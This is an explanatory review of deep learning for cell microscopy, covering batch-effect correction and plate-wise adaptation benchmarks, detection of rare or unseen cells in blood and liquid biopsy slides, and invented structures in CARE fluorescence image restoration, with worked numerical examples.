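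The drop within a single plate is surprising because the wells there share a cell culture and a preparation session. A likely explanation is that each well contains one cell line and therefore one label, so anything peculiar to a well predicts the disease in held-out images of that well. In COOS, new wells on the same plates hardly raised the error. Each protein there occupied many wells on several plates, so a network gained less by memorising any one well.

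The same study shows that a common visual check is unreliable. Researchers often inspect a map of the latent space and take mixing between cells from different batches as a good sign. Adversarial training doubled a numerical score of this mixing, from 0.54 to 1.08, but did not improve performance on new plates.

Results were less uniform on a second dataset, which contains cells from a single lung cancer line under 101 drug treatments. The uncorrected network scored 0.57 on held-out images, 0.42 on new plates and only 0.04 on a new series, so most of the drop came with the full repeat of the experiment.

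### Adapting to each plate

One remedy is to let the network adjust itself to each new plate. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, where "batch" means a group of images that the network processes together and has nothing to do with experimental batches. For an activation x in one channel, the layer computes

x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel across the group, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. After training, a network ordinarily uses stored values of μ and σ. Adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN) replaces them with values from the new plate's own images, which need no labels.

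Suppose the stored values are μ = 10 and σ = 2, with γ = 1 and β = 0, and stronger staining on a new plate adds 4 to every activation. A typical cell now has an activation of 14. Normalizing with the stored values gives 2, which in training would have indicated an unusual cell. AdaBN uses the plate's own mean, 14, and gives 0, as for a typical training cell.

Developers can also build adaptation into training. Lin and Lu (2022), in *Incorporating knowledge of plates in batch normalization improves generalization of deep learning*, match the groups of images used in training to the experimental groups, and *RxRx1* (2023) likewise draws each training group from a single experimental batch. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (2020) trains a network to adapt by having it adapt to many groups, and ARM-BN is the version for batch normalisation. In the comparisons that follow, AdaBN adapts a network only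 after training, while ARM-BN also adapts it during training.

*Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (Tong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares plate-wise normalisation to illumination correction, since both estimate a technical pattern by averaging many images. The average also includes biology, which is a weakness of both methods. Suppose the staining on a plate is normal but every well contains a drug that adds 4 to the activation. The plate's mean is again 14 and AdaBN again gives 0, but this time it has erased the drug's effect. A change in the mix of treatments, which is a label shift, can therefore cause errors in the correction.

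### Why control wells help

Control wells offer a way to measure the technical offset without the drugs. Sanchez-Fernandez, Pinetz and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Domain Gap in Biomedical Imaging by In-Context Control Samples*, propose CS-ARM-BN, a form of ARM-BN that computes μ and σ from a plate's negative controls and treated wells together. Their argument concerns the error in estimating a plate's technical offset. Let C be the number of control images, L the number of treated images, s² the variance between images and m the average effect of the treatments. The expected squared errors are

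- treated images only: m² + s²/L
- controls only: s²/C
- both together: (L/(L + C))² · m² + s²/(L + C)

Treated images outnumber the unbiased controls but are biased by the average treatment effect, m. With 48 treated images, 16 controls, s² = 16 and m = 1, the error is 1.33 using treated images alone, 1.00 using controls alone and 0.81 using both. With m = 2, the errors are 4.33, 1.00 and 2.50, so controls alone work best. The formula therefore supports combining the images only when the average treatment effect is fairly small.

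Mixing worked better even under strong label shift. Sanchez-Fernandez and colleagues trained networks on JUMP-CP images to recognise eight ways drugs act on cells. Only one compound represented each, so the task was in practice to tell eight compounds apart, and guessing would score 0.125. When the networks were transferred between two laboratories with a strongly skewed mix of treatments, CS-ARM-BN scored 0.825, and a network trained and adapted with controls alone scored 0.663. A network that was trained in the ordinary way and then switched to controls scored 0.125, no better than guessing, so the rest of the network has to learn to work with control-based values.

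The accuracies below come from the same study. The middle columns are for networks trained in laboratory 3 and tested in laboratory 8, then the reverse.

| Method | New batches, same laboratory | Lab 3 to lab 8 | Lab 8 to lab 3 | New batches, strong label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.862 | 0.670 | 0.498 | 0.862 |
| AdaBN | 0.928 | 0.838 | 0.787 | 0.229 |
| ARM-BN | 0.935 | 0.874 | 0.795 | 0.228 |
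| CS-ARM-BN | 0.930 | 0.884 | 0.776 | 0.894 |

On familiar batches, the unadapted network scored 0.939 in laboratory 3 and 0.974 in laboratory 8. Adaptation recovered almost all of the loss on new batches from the same laboratory, but a clear gap remained between laboratories.

The last column shows that AdaBN and ARM-BN did far worse than an unadapted network when the mix of treatments was skewed. The researchers kept the number of images constant, so a smaller sample can't explain the drop. Such a mix is realistic because drug screens often test a narrow group of related compounds.

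The preprint claims that adaptation can effectively neutralise batch effects. The abstract of the conference version, *Stabilizing In-Context Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Biomedical Images Through Controls*, claims only that it substantially improves robustness, a claim that better fits the results between laboratories.

Researchers can also use controls to correct a network's output without changing the network. Typical variation normalisation subtracts the average latent vector of a plate's controls, then rescales so that controls have the same spread on every plate. Sanchez-Fernandez and colleagues applied it to CA-MAE, a microscopy foundation model whose large-scale pretraining had not removed batch effects. A simple classifier on CA-MAE's features scored 0.747 in laboratory 3 but only 0.389 in laboratory 8, and the correction raised the laboratory 8 score to 0.688.

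### Removing batch information

The rival approach is to train a network whose features do not depend on the batch, so that it needs no adjustment when a new plate arrives. The adversarial version, DANN, adds a second output that predicts the batch from the network's features. This output learns to minimise its own loss, L_batch, while the rest of the network minimises

L_label − λ · L_batch

The main network is therefore trained to make the batch hard to predict, and λ sets the weight of this objective. *RxRx1* does this by reversing the sign of the gradient that passes from the batch output into the rest of the network. CORAL, another form of invariant training, penalises differences in feature covariance between groups of images, to encourage features to vary together in the same way in every group.

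Confounding between treatment and batch limits both methods. If all treated cells come from batch 1 and all untreated cells from batch 2, any feature that distinguishes the treatments also distinguishes the batches. DANN would then penalise the information needed to tell treated cells from untreated ones.

DANN and CORAL have had uneven results. In the experiments by Sanchez-Fernandez and colleagues, DANN raised accuracy on new batches from 0.862 to 0.911. Between laboratories, its accuracy was 0.639 in one direction and 0.324 in the other, both worse than with no adaptation. CORAL helped in all three tests, with accuracies of 0.893 on new batches and 0.804 and 0.697 between laboratories, but AdaBN scored higher each time. CORAL also used unlabelled test images during training, which a laboratory would not have for plates it has yet to make.

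Tong and colleagues expose a network to artificial batch effects during training. Their method, ABRA, shifts the means and standard deviations of the network's features in the direction that most harms classification, then trains the network to classify correctly despite the shift. They report the best results to date on two versions of RxRx1, a large set of images of cells with individual genes suppressed.

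In interventional style transfer, Pernice and colleagues use a generator network to redraw each training image as if it came from another batch, guided by the means and standard deviations of another image's features. This pairs treatments with batches at random, which weakens the link between them. At test time, the generator redraws each new image in the style of a training batch.

A generator of this kind can hallucinate. StarGANv2, an existing style transfer network, produced convincing images but altered the cells, and a classifier trained on its output scored 0.20 even on ordinary held-out images. Pernice and colleagues therefore gave their generator direct access to the original image's features and penalised large changes to its pixels. They also penalised changes in the class a fixed network assigned to the image. That network had learned from the confounded data, so the class penalty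 could preserve some batch signatures along with the biology.

Their generator improved the scores on new material in both datasets. On the lung cancer cells, it raised the score on a new series from 0.04 to 0.31, still well below the 0.53 on held-out images. Its score of 0.70 on new plates was higher than its held-out score, which suggests the two tests differed in difficulty.

Many laboratories correct tables of cell measurements instead of images. Ravi and colleagues show the need for it with JUMP-CP positive controls: before correction, measurements of the same compound form separate clusters for separate batches. Their method, BALANS, replaces each measurement with an average over similar ones, and judges similarity by

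A = exp(−d²/r²)

where d is the distance between cell profiles i and j, and r is the distance from i to its k-th nearest neighbour in j's batch. If a whole batch lies far from i, r is large too, so its closest members still count as neighbours. In the largest and most varied of their tests, BALANS improved the average evaluation score by more than 30% over uncorrected data.

Caruzzo and Ye (2025), in *CellPainTR*, object that the standard correction tools, ComBat and Harmony, must reprocess the whole collection whenever a new laboratory adds data. Their network takes a learned code for the laboratory as an extra input. They report that, without retraining, it outperformed methods fitted directly to a dataset it had not seen.

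### BatchBench

*BatchBench* (Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer, 2026) sets a much harder task, in which a network must identify which of 2,000 compounds the cells in a single JUMP-CP image received. Eight laboratories supply the training images, a ninth supplies images for choosing between models, and four others supply the test images, which the organisers keep private. Guessing would score 0.0005.

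The organisers report accuracy separately for eight positive controls, 293 reference compounds chosen to cover many biological targets, and the remaining rare compounds, which have about 12 public images each. They tested these methods, all but the last on the same small network design:

| Method | Overall | Positive controls | Reference compounds | Rare compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.175 | 0.465 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
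| DANN | 0.170 | 0.465 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| deepCORAL | 0.201 | 0.502 | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| AdaBN | 0.244 | 0.646 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| TENT | 0.249 | 0.661 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| CS-ARM-BN | 0.256 | 0.660 | 0.031 | 0.004 |
| ARM-BN | 0.260 | 0.665 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |

TENT works like AdaBN but also adjusts γ and β to make the network's predictions more confident. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose language model, received the images and a list of chemical structures without any training on the task. It named 41 of 46,150 correctly, compared with about 23 expected from uniform guessing.

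Adaptation raised accuracy on the eight positive-control compounds from 46.5% to 66.5%, but these compounds account for about 92% of the best entry's correct answers. On rare compounds, the trained networks' accuracy stayed below 1%, which is several times better than guessing but too low to be useful for identifying a new drug's effect.

In Topf and colleagues' table, invariant training with deepCORAL beat the unadapted network overall, nearly matched ARM-BN on the reference compounds and did best on the rare ones. They nevertheless conclude that invariant training brings no improvement, citing DANN.

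CS-ARM-BN did no better than ARM-BN here, although it had outperformed ARM-BN under label shift in the earlier experiments. One possible reason is that it had no controls from the new plates. The organisers describe control images from the training laboratories only, and the test set contains only treated cells.

The public and test images differ in their mix of compounds as well as in laboratory. Positive controls fall from 51% of the public images to 36% of the test images, reference compounds rise from 25% to 55%, and rare compounds fall from 24% to 9%. This shift changes overall accuracy even if accuracy within each group stays the same. Weighting the unadapted network's test accuracies for the three groups by the public mix would give an overall accuracy of 0.24 instead of 0.175.

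The table also omits accuracy for familiar laboratories, so readers cannot tell from it how much accuracy fell. The accuracy of 0.012 on the reference compounds might reflect a severe batch effect, or the task might be nearly impossible from a single image even without one. The paper's compound counts need clarifying too, because its three public groups add up to 2,227 compounds instead of 2,000.

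### Detecting a failing plate

Adaptation benchmarks measure whether a model is right, but not whether it could warn a user when it is wrong. BatchBench requires one answer per image, with no confidence score and no option to abstain. A network with an accuracy of 0.260 could have confidence scores that perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, in which case a biologist could trust the most confident quarter, or it could have scores that are useless for telling them apart. Sanchez-Fernandez et al. and Pernice et al. also judge their methods mainly by the predicted labels.

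A fair test of a confidence score on BatchBench would calculate the AUC separately for positive controls and for other compounds, and would also check whether average confidence on a plate tracks accuracy on that plate. Without these checks, a score that only distinguishes positive controls from other compounds would look useful. With ARM-BN's accuracies, it would separate correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of about 0.88, because nearly all the correct answers are positive controls, but it would not identify the plates where accuracy is low.

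Some adaptation methods may make confidence less informative. TENT adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p_k · log p_k

where p_k is the probability of class *k*. H is lowest when one class has all the probability, whether or not it is the correct class. Under the strongest label shift in the experiments by Sanchez-Fernandez and colleagues, TENT's accuracy fell to 0.156, barely above guessing, although its training objective rewarded confident answers throughout.

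Control wells provide a check that does not depend on confidence. An analyst can average the latent vectors of a new plate's negative controls and compare the result with earlier plates, using

D² = (v − v₀)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − v₀)

where v is the new plate's average, v₀ is the mean of the earlier plates' averages, and S is the covariance of those averages. In one dimension, D is the difference divided by the usual spread between plates. If earlier plate averages vary with a standard deviation of 2, a plate 7 units away has D = 3.5 and deserves attention.

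A plate's distance from earlier plates is best measured against the spread between plate averages. Suppose single wells vary with a standard deviation of 4 and each plate has 16 controls, so the standard error of a plate's average is 1. If plate averages vary with a standard deviation of 2, a plate 4 units from the earlier average is only two standard deviations away, but dividing by the standard error would make it look extreme. A latent vector may also have hundreds of components, and estimating S reliably would then take far more plates than most laboratories have, so the analyst can first reduce the vectors to a few main directions.

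Because the controls receive no drug, a new drug's effect can't cause an unusual D, which points instead to the equipment, the preparation or the cell stock. For the same reason, the check misses failures confined to treated wells. In the label shift experiment, AdaBN failed because the mix of drugs had changed, and negative controls would not have shown this. The check can also raise false alarms, since a network may still perform well despite a large shift in the controls.

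Positive controls directly test the network's predictions, because the analyst knows which drug each well contains. If a plate has 32 such wells and the network normally identifies 94% of them, it should get about 30 right. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation between plates should be only about 1.3, so 20 correct predictions would clearly indicate a failure. A good result is less informative, because the network may still perform poorly on other compounds. In BatchBench, ARM-BN identified two-thirds of the positive controls but only 3.5% of the reference compounds. Positive controls also usually occupy the same wells on every plate, so a network could recognise some of them by position.

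The analyst can also test whether the latent space contains batch information by training a small classifier to predict the plate or batch from latent vectors. This works best on negative controls alone. If plates contain different drugs, the classifier could identify the plates from the drugs' effects, and a high score would not be evidence of technical differences. With equal numbers of control wells from ten plates, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so 60% on held-out wells would show that clear batch signatures remain.

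For a new plate, the classifier can instead learn to separate that plate's controls from those on older plates. An AUC near 0.5 means it found no difference. Even two ordinary plates may be easy to tell apart, so the analyst should repeat the test on pairs of older plates to learn what AUC is normal.

A foundation model's latent space may contain batch information that a downstream classifier ignores. To check whether the classifier relies on it, the analyst can train the classifier several times, leaving out a different batch each time, and measure its accuracy on the missing batch. If D or the batch classifier's AUC is high for the batches with poor accuracy, that measure is worth using as an alarm for new plates.

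## Rare and unseen cell states

Batch effects change how familiar cells look. A sample may also contain cells that were rare in the training images or absent from them. Networks tend to fail on both kinds, but for different reasons, and a remedy for rare cells does not help with cells the training images lacked.

### Rare in training, or absent from it

A rare cell state has little influence on the average loss. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training images show a rare cell type, and the network gives the correct label a probability of only 1% on each. With the usual classification loss, −log p, each of these images has a loss of 4.6, but together they add just 0.0046 to the average. Reducing the loss on common cells from 0.050 to 0.045 lowers the average by 0.0050, more than learning the rare type perfectly would. A network that mislabels all ten rare cells can still have an accuracy of 99.9%.

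Averaging sensitivity over the classes, so that each counts equally, reveals poor performance on rare classes that overall accuracy can hide. In *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology*, Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2025) compared their network, CytoDiffusion, with two conventional classifiers on 4,996 labelled blood cell images from ten classes of widely differing size. CytoDiffusion had an accuracy of 0.894, and the better conventional classifier, EfficientNetV2-M, had 0.879. Their class-averaged sensitivities were 0.898 and 0.853, a gap three times as large.

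Developers can give rare images more weight in the loss or train on fewer common ones. With only a dozen examples, though, a network may memorise them, and in BatchBench the trained networks' accuracy on rare compounds stayed below 1%. Deltadahl and colleagues also trained on 10, 20 or 50 images per class, and CytoDiffusion beat both conventional networks on all four of their datasets. Every class was equally small, so the experiment measured learning from few images and did not test whether large classes lower accuracy on a small one.

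Reweighting can't help with a cell state that is absent from the training data, because the loss has no term for it. A classifier with eight labels must mislabel every cell of a ninth type, often with high confidence. Adding an "other" class helps only with objects that resemble the examples in that class.

### Classifying by removing noise

CytoDiffusion is a generative classifier. It learns what each class looks like and picks the class that best fits a new image, whereas a conventional classifier learns what separates the known classes. Deltadahl and colleagues built CytoDiffusion by further training Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, on blood cell images with the cell type as an extra input.

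To classify an image, the program first compresses it into an array of numbers, z₀, and mixes in random noise ε:

z_t = √a_t · z₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise level t rises. The network receives z_t, t and a candidate class c, and returns an estimate ε̂ of the noise. If the cell really is a neutrophil, the network can usually separate cell from noise more accurately with "neutrophil" as its input than with "monocyte". The program tries every class on the same noisy array, repeats this with fresh noise, and chooses the class with the smallest average of

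w_t · ‖ε − ε̂(z_t, t, c)‖²

where w_t sets how much each noise level counts. This error stands in for −log p(x | c), the negative log-probability of the image given the class. Choosing the smallest error then amounts to applying Bayes' rule with all classes equally common, so the program does not mark a class down for being rare.

The program drops a class once that class is clearly behind the others, after at least 20 rounds. An image takes 42 rounds and 1.8 seconds on average, and the time grows with the number of classes. At that speed, a slide with 2.5 million cells would take 52 days.

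A normality score then measures how clearly one class has a lower error than the others. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, describes the calculation. The program divides the class errors by their mean and finds the average gap between the smallest error and the others. It then subtracts the average gap among those others. The table applies this to four invented cells and four known classes.

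| Cell | Errors for the four classes | Normality score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear example of class 1 | 0.70, 1.10, 1.10, 1.10 | 0.40 |
| Equally unlike all four classes | 0.97, 1.01, 1.01, 1.01 | 0.04 |
| Halfway between classes 1 and 2 | 0.80, 0.80, 1.20, 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Poor fit everywhere, but nearest to class 1 | 1.40, 2.20, 2.20, 2.20 | 0.40 |

A low score can therefore indicate a new kind of cell or an ambiguous example of two familiar kinds. The last row is more troubling because its errors are twice those of the first row, but dividing by the mean removes the difference. The score discards the overall quality of the fit and keeps only the contrast between classes, although the usual argument for generative models is that they represent unfamiliar images poorly. Softmax has a similar weakness. However, the division also prevents harmless blur that doubles every error from making an ordinary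 neutrophil look abnormal.

### Withholding a class

To test the score, Deltadahl and colleagues removed a cell type from the training data and checked whether the program flagged it at test time. In one dataset they withheld 5,036 images of blasts, immature cells whose presence in the blood can be a sign of leukaemia. In two others they withheld erythroblasts, immature red blood cells that still have a nucleus (1,513 and 191 images). They compared CytoDiffusion with ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier, and computed the ViT's score from its logits.

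CytoDiffusion flagged blasts with a sensitivity of 0.905 and a specificity of 0.962, while the ViT's sensitivity was 0.281. A poorly chosen threshold is unlikely to fully explain the ViT's low sensitivity, because the preprint's AUCs for blasts also differ widely, at 0.982 for CytoDiffusion and 0.698 for the ViT. The published paper's headline AUCs of 0.990 and 0.916 probably refer to the larger set of erythroblasts, for which the preprint reports 0.990 and 0.918. On both erythroblast sets, CytoDiffusion was more sensitive than the ViT and kept a high specificity.

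The advantage on blasts is large, but the comparison was only with an anomaly score based on a ViT's logits. Distances in the ViT's latent space or a deep ensemble might have done better. Testing on only two withheld cell types also doesn't establish how well the score would work on a state that differs only slightly from a known class.

The proportions in the test were unusual too. In the split that the preprint describes, the test set contained about 2,200 normal cells and all 5,036 blasts, so about 98% of the flags would be correct. If a patient's sample had 200 white cells, 2 of them blasts, the same detector would flag an average of 1.8 blasts and 7.5 normal cells. A healthy sample of 200 cells would produce 7.6 flags, give or take 2.7, so someone would have to look at the flagged cells, because their number could not distinguish this patient from a healthy person.

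### Searching a slide for a few cells

The imbalance is far greater in a liquid biopsy, a test for signs of cancer in blood. Circulating tumour cells may number fewer than one per million white blood cells, and they vary in appearance. *Unsupervised detection of rare events in liquid biopsy assays* (Murgoitio-Esandi, Tessone and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method that searches for cells that are rare, without specifying what they look like.

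The researchers photograph a slide in four fluorescence channels and cut the image into about 2.5 million tiles, each 32 pixels wide and typically containing one to four cells. The channels show DNA, cytokeratins, vimentin, and a pair of markers for immune cells and blood vessel lining. Cytokeratins are proteins of epithelial cells, the source of most breast cancers. Vimentin is found in connective tissue cells and many white cells. The researchers add slight noise to every tile and train a denoising autoencoder to recover the original. Training takes one pass through the tiles, or about 30 minutes per slide. The program measures how far each tile's reconstruction is from the original in each channel, combines the errors, and keeps the 2,500 tiles with the largest totals. The immune and vessel channel has a weight of zero because ordinary white cells would otherwise dominate the ranking.

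The survey *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* describes the usual version of this approach, in which the autoencoder learns from normal images only. Here the training data includes rare cells, but too few to affect the average loss much. The autoencoder therefore learns them poorly, which would be a problem in a classifier but allows this detector to find them.

Murgoitio-Esandi and colleagues also offer a mathematical justification. For weak noise, an ideal denoiser's correction is proportional to the gradient of log p(x), which is usually large where data are sparse. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best denoiser multiplies its input by 0.8, so the error, measured as the distance it moves the input, is 0.2 for an input of 1 and 0.8 for a more extreme input of 4.

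This argument fails for rare cells that closely resemble one another. They form a small, tight cluster, and log p peaks at its centre, where the gradient is zero whether the cluster holds ten cells or a million. An ideal denoiser would reconstruct these cells well, so the detector would miss them. Detection therefore depends partly on the network failing to learn the rare cluster, and longer training could make detection worse. *MFF-AE*, a study of quality control in mass spectrometry, reports a similar failure, in which an autoencoder learned to reconstruct some anomalous samples, so their errors did not stand out.

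### Why most flags are false

Suppose a slide has 2.5 million tiles, 10 of which contain a rare cell, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The detector would find 9 of the 10 tiles and raise 2.5 million × 0.001 = 2,500 false alarms, so about one in 280 of the tiles it flags would contain a rare cell.

A flag multiplies the odds that a tile is rare by 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. That is strong evidence, but it raises the odds only from about 1:250,000 to about 1:280. For half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 280,000.

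Murgoitio-Esandi and colleagues examined blood from 11 patients with late-stage breast cancer, using one slide per patient. An older, partly manual procedure called OCULAR had found an average of 8 relevant events per slide, where an event is usually a cell but can be a fragment without a nucleus. The new program kept 2,500 tiles per slide, which reduced the search a thousandfold, although nearly all of the remaining tiles would still be uninteresting. Two experts confirmed 157 events among the 27,500 tiles.

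The researchers first measured sensitivity on nine slides of healthy blood to which they had added cultured breast cancer cells, blood vessel cells or both. The top 2,500 tiles contained 98.5% of the added cells. This figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the noise level, training length and channel weights using the same slides. On the patients' slides, the top 2,500 tiles contained an average of 74.6% of the events that OCULAR had found, with a range of 0% to 100%.

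The program recovered all cells with DNA and cytokeratin signals but no vimentin or immune signal. For cells with only DNA and vimentin signals, it recovered an average of 38.9%. Many white cells also contain vimentin, so cells in this second group may be biologically rare without looking unusual. The AUC for this group was still 0.978, but the AUC includes thresholds that would flag hundreds of thousands of tiles, so the share recovered in the first 2,500 is much more informative for a search like this.

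Even that share overstates how complete the search was, because the experts saw only tiles that at least one of the two procedures had selected. The new program found 157 events and OCULAR found 79, including 66 that both found. If the two procedures missed events independently, the overlap would imply a total of 157 × 79 / 66, or about 188, compared with the 170 found. The procedures probably tend to miss the same inconspicuous cells, in which case the true total is higher.

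Whether a cell counts as rare also depends on how the program describes it. Naghdloo, Tessone and colleagues (2025), in *Representation learning enables robust single cell phenotyping in whole slide liquid biopsy*, used slides of the same type but outlined each cell and applied standard statistical outlier detectors. For the added breast cancer cells, the best AUC with features from a neural network was 0.954. With hand-designed measurements, the same detector scored 0.517, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. For the vessel cells, the corresponding AUCs were 0.938 and 0.811.

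### Learning what is normal from control wells

Untreated wells in drug screens provide examples of normal cells. In *Anomaly detection for high-content image-based phenotypic cell profiling*, Shpigler, Kolet and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on measurements from these control wells so that its reconstruction errors would show how treated cells differ from normal ones.

An autoencoder can detect unusual combinations of measurements that are each unremarkable alone. Suppose nucleus area and cell area have a correlation of 0.9 in control wells, and a drug produces cells whose nucleus area is one standard deviation above average and whose total area is one standard deviation below. Each value is common, but the expected cell area for a nucleus of that size is 0.9 standard deviations above average, so the actual area is 1.9 standard deviations lower than expected. The typical error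 is only about 0.44 standard deviations, so the combination is highly unusual.

Shpigler and colleagues tested the method on four public Cell Painting datasets. The anomaly-based description was more reproducible than two standard ways of describing the cells, and better at identifying how drugs act. It also complemented the standard descriptions, and the researchers could trace an anomaly to the relationships between measurements that caused it. If an anomaly comes from the relation between nucleus and cell size, for example, an analyst can check that relation in the images. A single anomaly score does not show what to check. However, an out-of-focus well can disturb the same relation.

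### Debris, staining faults and new biology

The main objection to anomaly detection in microscopy is that an anomaly score measures how unusual an image is, and dust or a staining fault can be as unusual as a new cell state. The withheld-class tests of Deltadahl and colleagues did not measure this confusion, because the withheld cells had the same staining and came from the same microscopes as the familiar ones. A harder test would withhold both a cell type and a set of artefacts, then calculate the AUC for telling one from the other. Their dataset would allow this, since it has a labelled artefact class.

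The liquid biopsy program also picked up artefacts, including bright specks in the cytokeratin channel, blurs and streaks. Murgoitio-Esandi and colleagues removed many of them by location. If the 10,000 highest-scoring tiles were spread evenly over the slide's 2,304 camera frames, each frame would contain about four. The program discards any frame with more than 25, on the assumption that artefacts cluster and tumour cells do not. This usually removes less than 2% of the image, including any tumour cells there, but leaves isolated specks.

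Of the new program's 157 confirmed events, 73 had a cytokeratin signal but no DNA. The researchers suspect that these are large particles shed by tumours, but acknowledge that clumps of the staining antibody look similar and are hard to rule out with four colours. OCULAR found only 9 such events. Without this category, the totals are 84 for the new program and 70 for OCULAR, so the claim that the new program found twice as many events depends heavily on whether these are tumour particles.

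One way to reduce false alarms is to pass the flagged cells to a second classifier. If it kept 95% of the 9 true cells in the earlier example and 2% of the 2,500 false alarms, about 9 true cells and 50 false alarms would remain. *Deep learning-based identification and quantification of rare circulating hybrid cells* (Rounds, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tried this two-stage approach in mice to find cells with both an epithelial and an immune marker. A brightness filter reduced 1,065,512 cells to 10,176 candidates, which a network then sorted. The network was trained on labels agreed on by several people who did not know which mice had tumours.

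The researchers tested the network on mice absent from its training data. Its median AUC was between 0.918 and 0.951 in four of the five tumour-bearing mice they could evaluate, but 0.338 in the fifth, which is worse than chance. The second stage can therefore fail under distribution shift, like the original classifier. The network also labelled about 50 cells per 50,000 as positive in tumour-free mice, compared with 158 in tumour-bearing mice. If the positives in tumour-free mice are all background, nearly a third of those in tumour-bearing mice are background too.

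A second classifier is also limited to a fixed list of classes. It can learn from examples to reject known types of debris and accept known cell types, but a new cell state belongs to neither group. The approach is therefore much better suited to finding known rare cells than unknown ones.

Comparing replicate wells can help separate biological effects from random artefacts without such a list. If debris or a local staining fault makes 5% of wells look abnormal at random, the chance that all three replicates of one treatment are affected is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. In a screen of 2,000 treatments, we'd expect 0.25 false discoveries of this kind. This assumes that faults affect replicates independently. If a treatment occupies the same border well on every plate, or the drug itself fluoresces or forms crystals, the artefact will repeat as reliably as a biological effect. Moving replicates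 to different positions addresses the border-well problem, but detecting a fluorescent drug requires an extra control, such as wells with the drug and no dyes.

An analyst can also compare a repeatable anomaly with the effects of known drugs. *Retrieval-Based Evaluation of Cell Painting Feature Spaces Reveals Differences* describes the principle behind this comparison as guilt by association, meaning that treatments that change cells in similar ways are likely to affect the same targets or pathways. A match would be good evidence of real biology, although a truly new state might not match anything. Patient samples rarely provide such replicates, and a single circulating tumour cell can't be sampled twice.

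Human review is the usual way to handle them, and anomaly detection makes it practical by reducing the number of tiles to check. At three seconds per tile, 2,500 tiles take about two hours, while 2.5 million would take 87 days without a break. In the breast cancer study, one of two experts narrowed 27,500 tiles to 609 candidates, which both then judged independently. Their Cohen's kappa for the type of event was 0.775, which Murgoitio-Esandi and colleagues call moderate agreement (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

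Expert labels can be wrong even for ordinary blood cells. In a preprint by Deltadahl and colleagues, two additional experts reviewed 816 images on which a network disagreed with the original label, and they changed 407 of the labels. An expert reviewing a flagged cell also has only the image that the detector had. Naghdloo and colleagues used extra protein markers to label their reference cells, which showed that some tumour cells carry an immune protein and others are coated in platelets. Both kinds have the same combination of signals in the four-colour images, because one channel combines the immune marker with a marker found on platelets. The network mistook some cells of one kind for the other, and people find the two kinds extremely hard to tell apart without the extra markers.

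## Structures invented by image restoration

After restoration, part of an image comes from the network's prior and may show something that was never in the sample. But an expert reviewing a flagged cell usually assumes that the image shows what the microscope recorded.

### Content-aware restoration

One of the first subjects of CARE, a fluorescence restoration method introduced in 2018, was the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea*, which flinches under moderate laser light even when anaesthetised. Light dim enough to avoid this makes the images too noisy to interpret. CARE's developers imaged dead, chemically preserved worms at several light levels and trained a network on about 17,000 pairs of dim and bright image blocks. They then used the network to restore recordings of living worms.

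CARE's developers took the bright images with 2.31 milliwatts of laser power for 30 milliseconds, and one set of dim images with 0.12 milliwatts for 10 milliseconds. The dim setting uses about 58 times less light, in line with the 60-fold reduction they report. Restoration also helped later analysis of beetle embryos. A simple program for outlining nuclei scored 0.65 on CARE's output and 0.47 on conventionally denoised images, where 1 means perfect overlap with expert outlines.

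When the light is cut 60-fold, a pixel that would have collected 600 photons collects about 10, and the random variation grows from 4% of the signal to 32%. A neighbouring structure that is 20% brighter gives 12 photons on average, which is too close to 10 to tell apart reliably from a single pixel. The network compensates by combining many pixels according to patterns that recur in its training images, such as the rounded outline of a nucleus.

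If a new sample has different patterns from the training images, the network combines the pixels wrongly. The developers therefore train a separate network for each organism, fluorescent label and microscope setting. In Laine and colleagues' comparison, a network trained on nuclei failed on actin. The developers saw only minimal hallucination in their own images, but their networks were mostly restoring the kind of specimen they were trained on. The developers also advise against using restored images to measure brightness, for example to count fluorescent molecules.

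Matched pairs are not always available. Microscopes blur most strongly along the depth axis, so there are no sharp depth slices to train on. CARE instead trains on sharp slices from the focal plane that have been artificially blurred, which assumes that structures look alike from both directions. For microtubules, the thin protein tubes of the cell skeleton, a CARE network was trained on computer-drawn tubes. Its output resembled that of an established super-resolution method that needs about 20 times as many frames. Because the training data contained only tubes, the network's reliability depends on how well the drawings represent the structures in the cell.

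### What a measurement leaves open

A general model of the measurement shows where a network has to guess:

y = Ax + n

Here x is the true brightness of every point in the sample, A describes what the instrument does to it, n is noise and y is the recording. For example, A can be blurring by a point spread function or adding neighbouring pixels together.

The null space of A is the set of all changes v for which Av = 0. Adding such a change to the sample x does not alter the recording, because A(x + v) = Ax. When a detector records only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, as in the earlier restoration example, the null space consists of all changes of the form (a, −a). A reading of 10 could come from (5, 5) or (10, 0), which differ by (5, −5).

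Suppose a network has trained only on thin filaments, each lying in one pixel of the pair. If the reading is 10, the true values are either (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the surrounding readings indicate which is more likely. If the left pixel has a 60% probability, a network trained to minimise squared error should output the average, (6, 4). A network trained to minimise absolute error, one of the losses that CARE uses, should output the median for each pixel, which gives (10, 0), a sharp filament in the left pixel despite a 40% chance that it lies in the right one.

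A diffuse sample with true values of (5, 5) can produce the same readings. The network then returns the same (10, 0), and the image shows a filament that does not exist.

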